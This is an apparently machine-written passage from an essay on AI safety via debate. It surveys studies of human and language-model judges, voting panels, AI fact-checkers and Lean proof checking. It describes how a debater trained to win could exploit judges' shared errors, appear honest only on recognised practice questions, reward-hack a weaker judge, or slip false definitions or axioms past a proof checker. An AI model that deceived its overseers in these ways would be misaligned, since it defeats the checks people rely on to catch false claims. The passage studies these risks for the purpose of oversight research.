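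The missing experiment is to train debaters on human verdicts and see what they learn. Researchers could use questions with known answers, reward the debaters only for winning, and check regularly whether the judges' accuracy was falling. Whenever one kind of false argument started to win, they could have an honest debater explain the mistake to new judges. If accuracy recovered, that would show that an honest opponent could correct the mistake. If most judges still sided with the false argument, the researchers would have found a mistake that debate alone can't correct. They would need to repeat this test as training continued, because a debater that can no longer exploit one mistake is rewarded for finding another.

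## Whether more judges, AI assistance or proof checkers repair the mistakes

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five judges the figure rises to 94%. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is right only 80% of the time.

On some claims, adding judges makes the verdict less likely to be right. If only 40% of people get a claim right, a majority of three gets it right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. A dishonest debater who has found such a claim would do better in front of a panel than in front of one judge.

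A majority vote has an advantage over the repeated checks that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose, because one judge's mistake alone can't get a true claim rejected. But developers still have to choose how to combine the verdicts, and Ought's accuracy varied from 55% to 69% depending on the settings it chose.

### How much voting helps people who check facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), 475 online workers rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and could research each sentence online. Individual ratings matched an answer key from high-quality human raters 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of about five workers matched it 80.6% of the time.

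If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five such workers would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled most of their raters. For example, workers who were right 88% of the time on 73% of the sentences, and 40% of the time on the rest, would produce almost exactly the two figures Jain and colleagues found. Voting would then remove nearly all the mistakes on the easier sentences, but on the harder ones the majority would be right only 32% of the time. Other splits would fit too, and errors in the answer key would look the same as mistakes the workers shared.

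Practice seems to have helped more than voting. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers after further rounds of the task, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time. Some of the gain may have come from weaker workers dropping out, but the result is encouraging for training judges.

### Debates in front of several judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested panels of judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in total and covered topics such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. The researchers hid no text from the judges, so the judges' existing beliefs could help or mislead them.

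Each judge first chose between two general statements about a topic. One pair was about whether scientists have built an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations per second. The judge then chose between two specific statements, reported a confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument about those statements, and chose again.

The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general one. For example, Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022. The false version called it the first public petascale computer, which would make it a thousand times slower. That sounds reasonable to someone who thinks exascale computers don't exist yet.

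Carro and colleagues wanted roughly half the judges in each experiment to hold the mistaken general belief. The split was usually close to even, and where it wasn't, a script randomly removed people from the larger group.

This design explains why the judges started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The mistaken general belief drew judges towards the false specific statement, and those who held it were right only 20% of the time before the debate. Judges with the correct general belief were right 62% of the time, and the two groups together averaged 41.3%.

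Accuracy after the debate also depends on the share of judges who held the correct general belief. If that share had been four in five, and debate had affected each group as it did here, accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65% instead of from 41% to 58%. The table shows accuracy before and after the arguments, with panels grouped by what most of their members believed.

| Who ruled | Everyone | Correct general belief | Mistaken general belief |
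|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Single judge, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Three judges, majority vote after debate | 43.1% → 62.5% | 66.7% → 83.3% | 19.4% → 41.7% |
| Three judges, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% → 65.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% | 19.4% → 44.4% |

In the single-judge debates, 21% of judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 20% switched to the right answer and 23% to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than debate produced.

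Carro and colleagues put together 72 panels, each made up of three people who had judged the same debate separately and never met, and worked out how each panel would have voted. A simple majority vote gave the correct answer in 45 panels. Weighting the votes by confidence was the best of the methods they tried, but it raised that number only to 47.

The researchers counted the panels' votes both before and after the debate, so most of the 20-point rise in accuracy came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the panel members, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Simple majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, so voting added about four points. The gain would have been nearly the same if the judges' errors were independent, since a majority vote of three such judges, each right 59% of the time, is right only 63% of the time. With 72 groups, chance could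 easily have moved the result by several points either way.

Voting did not help when most of a panel had started with the mistaken general belief; the majority was right slightly less often than a single judge with that belief. When most had started with the correct belief, the majority did 13 points better than a single judge. Each comparison rests on only 36 panels, but both results fit the arithmetic of majority voting, which strengthens whichever view is already more common.

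Discussion didn't help either. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

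Judges were somewhat more accurate when they were more confident. Among people who had judged a debate, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 gave an accuracy of 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts met it. Developers could discard the less confident verdicts, but they would then need another way to settle most of the claims, and about a quarter of the verdicts they kept would still be wrong.

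### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can find sources that a judge would miss, but it also gives the judge another opinion to rely on. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects with 80 online workers. The claims came from a collection of claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers, so they are closer to what a dishonest debater would choose than the claims in the biography studies. Half were true, and each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify.

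Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Ten Wikipedia passages raised this to 73%. An explanation from ChatGPT instead raised it to 74% and cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. ChatGPT itself was right on 78% of the claims. When it was wrong, workers who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers with no help and 54% for workers with the passages.

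People given passages still got more than a quarter of the claims wrong, even though the passages contained all the necessary evidence for about four-fifths of all the claims. Lay judges seem to do considerably worse on claims designed to mislead them than on ordinary facts about a celebrity's career.

Jain and colleagues kept some of the benefit and avoided the harm by showing people an AI fact-checker's evidence without its reasoning or verdicts. They built the fact-checker and tested nine ways of presenting its work, focusing on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. When it was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only its search results and quotes from web pages were right 79% of the time when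 it was right and 64% when it was wrong, which is no worse than the 62% for people without help.

Easy access to evidence may also protect people from a bad explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. They decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the correct ones, and adding a written explanation made no significant difference to either. But explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without an explanation).

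The evidence is less clear on whether judges should hear an AI system argue both sides. Another of Jain and colleagues' displays worked like a one-round debate, in which one analysis concluded that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. People who saw it did no better than people without help, and significantly worse than people who saw the quotes. But two-sided arguments helped in a small study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). The researchers asked high-school graduates whether an AI system had correctly answered questions from a difficult engineering entrance exam, when half the answers were wrong.

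| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The last column follows from Palod and colleagues' accuracy figures. An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not the answer was correct. Arguments on both sides helped them somewhat to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but they were still right only 60% of the time, and each condition had just 25 people.

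The two studies' results may differ because Jain and colleagues' workers could search the web, while the high-school graduates had little besides the arguments. Hidden-text experiments support this explanation, since debate helped judges who couldn't see the story but not those who could. If so, two-sided arguments would be most useful on claims that a judge can't look up, which are also the claims on which the judge is least able to catch a false argument.

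An assistant's usefulness also depends on how experienced its user is. Once Jain and colleagues' workers had more practice, the quotes no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

Dividing the sentences between the fact-checker and people gave the best results. Alone, the fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, well above the human majority's accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when Jain and colleagues used the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and the majority verdict of people with quotes for the rest.

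This might not carry over to debate. The fact-checker's confidence predicted its accuracy well on ordinary AI answers, which nobody had written to deceive it. A debater trained to win would look for false claims that the fact-checker confidently accepts, and those claims would never reach a person.

Judges also can't be expected to learn from experience alone which assistant to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss tricky questions about physics, probability and other subjects with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant more, following it 67% of the time and the unhelpful one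 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

A debate judge gets this kind of feedback only on practice questions, and an AI system that could recognise those questions might be honest only on them.

### Panels and critics with language models as judges

Language models will probably decide most debates, as Irving and colleagues expected, but they tend to share mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models mark solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems, with the correct answers provided. The best model was right 89.6% of the time, and combining the votes of three of the top five models added only 0.06 percentage points. Three models that were each right 89% of the time would together reach about 97% if their errors were independent. Letting the models discuss their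 verdicts made them less accurate in every set-up tested.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of language models, giving each model a correct or mistaken general belief through its instructions. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave way during discussion 29% of the time when they were correct and 21% of the time when they were wrong. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the researchers didn't report a similar comparison for people. Requiring these panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

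Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better. Outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer 28% of the time when they were wrong and 11% of the time when they were right, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds caused the improvement.

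Critics have a better record than extra votes, because a critic can tell a judge something new about a claim. Another copy of the same judge mostly repeats the first one's verdict. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three pairings of models. In those pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models learned to fool a weaker judge faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for the judge's weakness.

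### What a proof checker takes off the judge's hands

For some claims, a program can replace the judge's reasoning. Someone writes the claim and its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean. Lean then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if even one step in a million fails.

Using a proof checker such as Lean would remove many of the mistakes that people make about single steps of reasoning. Nobody would have to decide in a hurry whether 1,007 is prime. The mathematicians who disagreed about swapping a limit and an integral would have no reason to disagree, because Lean would reject the proof until someone added the missing justification. Belief bias wouldn't matter either, since Lean applies the same rules whether or not the conclusion sounds true.

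A proof checker also helps with the obfuscated arguments problem, because nobody has to find the hidden flaw. The debater must supply a complete formal proof, and the checker rejects flawed ones. But this requirement disadvantages honest debaters who have good reasons for a true answer but can't prove it.

The judge still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the debaters meant. Suppose Alice again claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, which sounds like the usual definition. But the number 1 also fits her definition, although mathematicians don't count it as a prime. With 1 included, 173 numbers below 1,024 fit, so Lean will accept her proof, which is valid for her definition but not for the usual one.

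Lean's conventions can also make a statement that looks right to a mathematician mean something else. Its ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Dividing a number by zero also gives 0. A debater could also add a false assumption as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, but someone has to read the list and recognise the one that doesn't belong.

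Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, but the judge must be able to read the formal language and know the subject. In advanced mathematics, a single line may depend on dozens of definitions. An AI system could translate the line into English, but then the judge would have to trust the translation.

An opponent can make this easier by testing the statement on a simple case. Bob can have Lean confirm that Alice's definition counts 1 as a prime, then point out that mathematicians don't. The judge can look that up without needing the definition explained. Like any other objection, this works only if Bob notices the trick.

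Most leaf claims aren't mathematical, and a proof checker can only test whether such a claim follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. It could confirm that a passport which takes two weeks will arrive before a flight five weeks away, but not that the passport office takes two weeks. In the iceberg debate, it could confirm that the water level follows from Archimedes' principle and the weights the debaters agreed on, but a person would still have to decide whether the air in the bubble is light enough to ignore.
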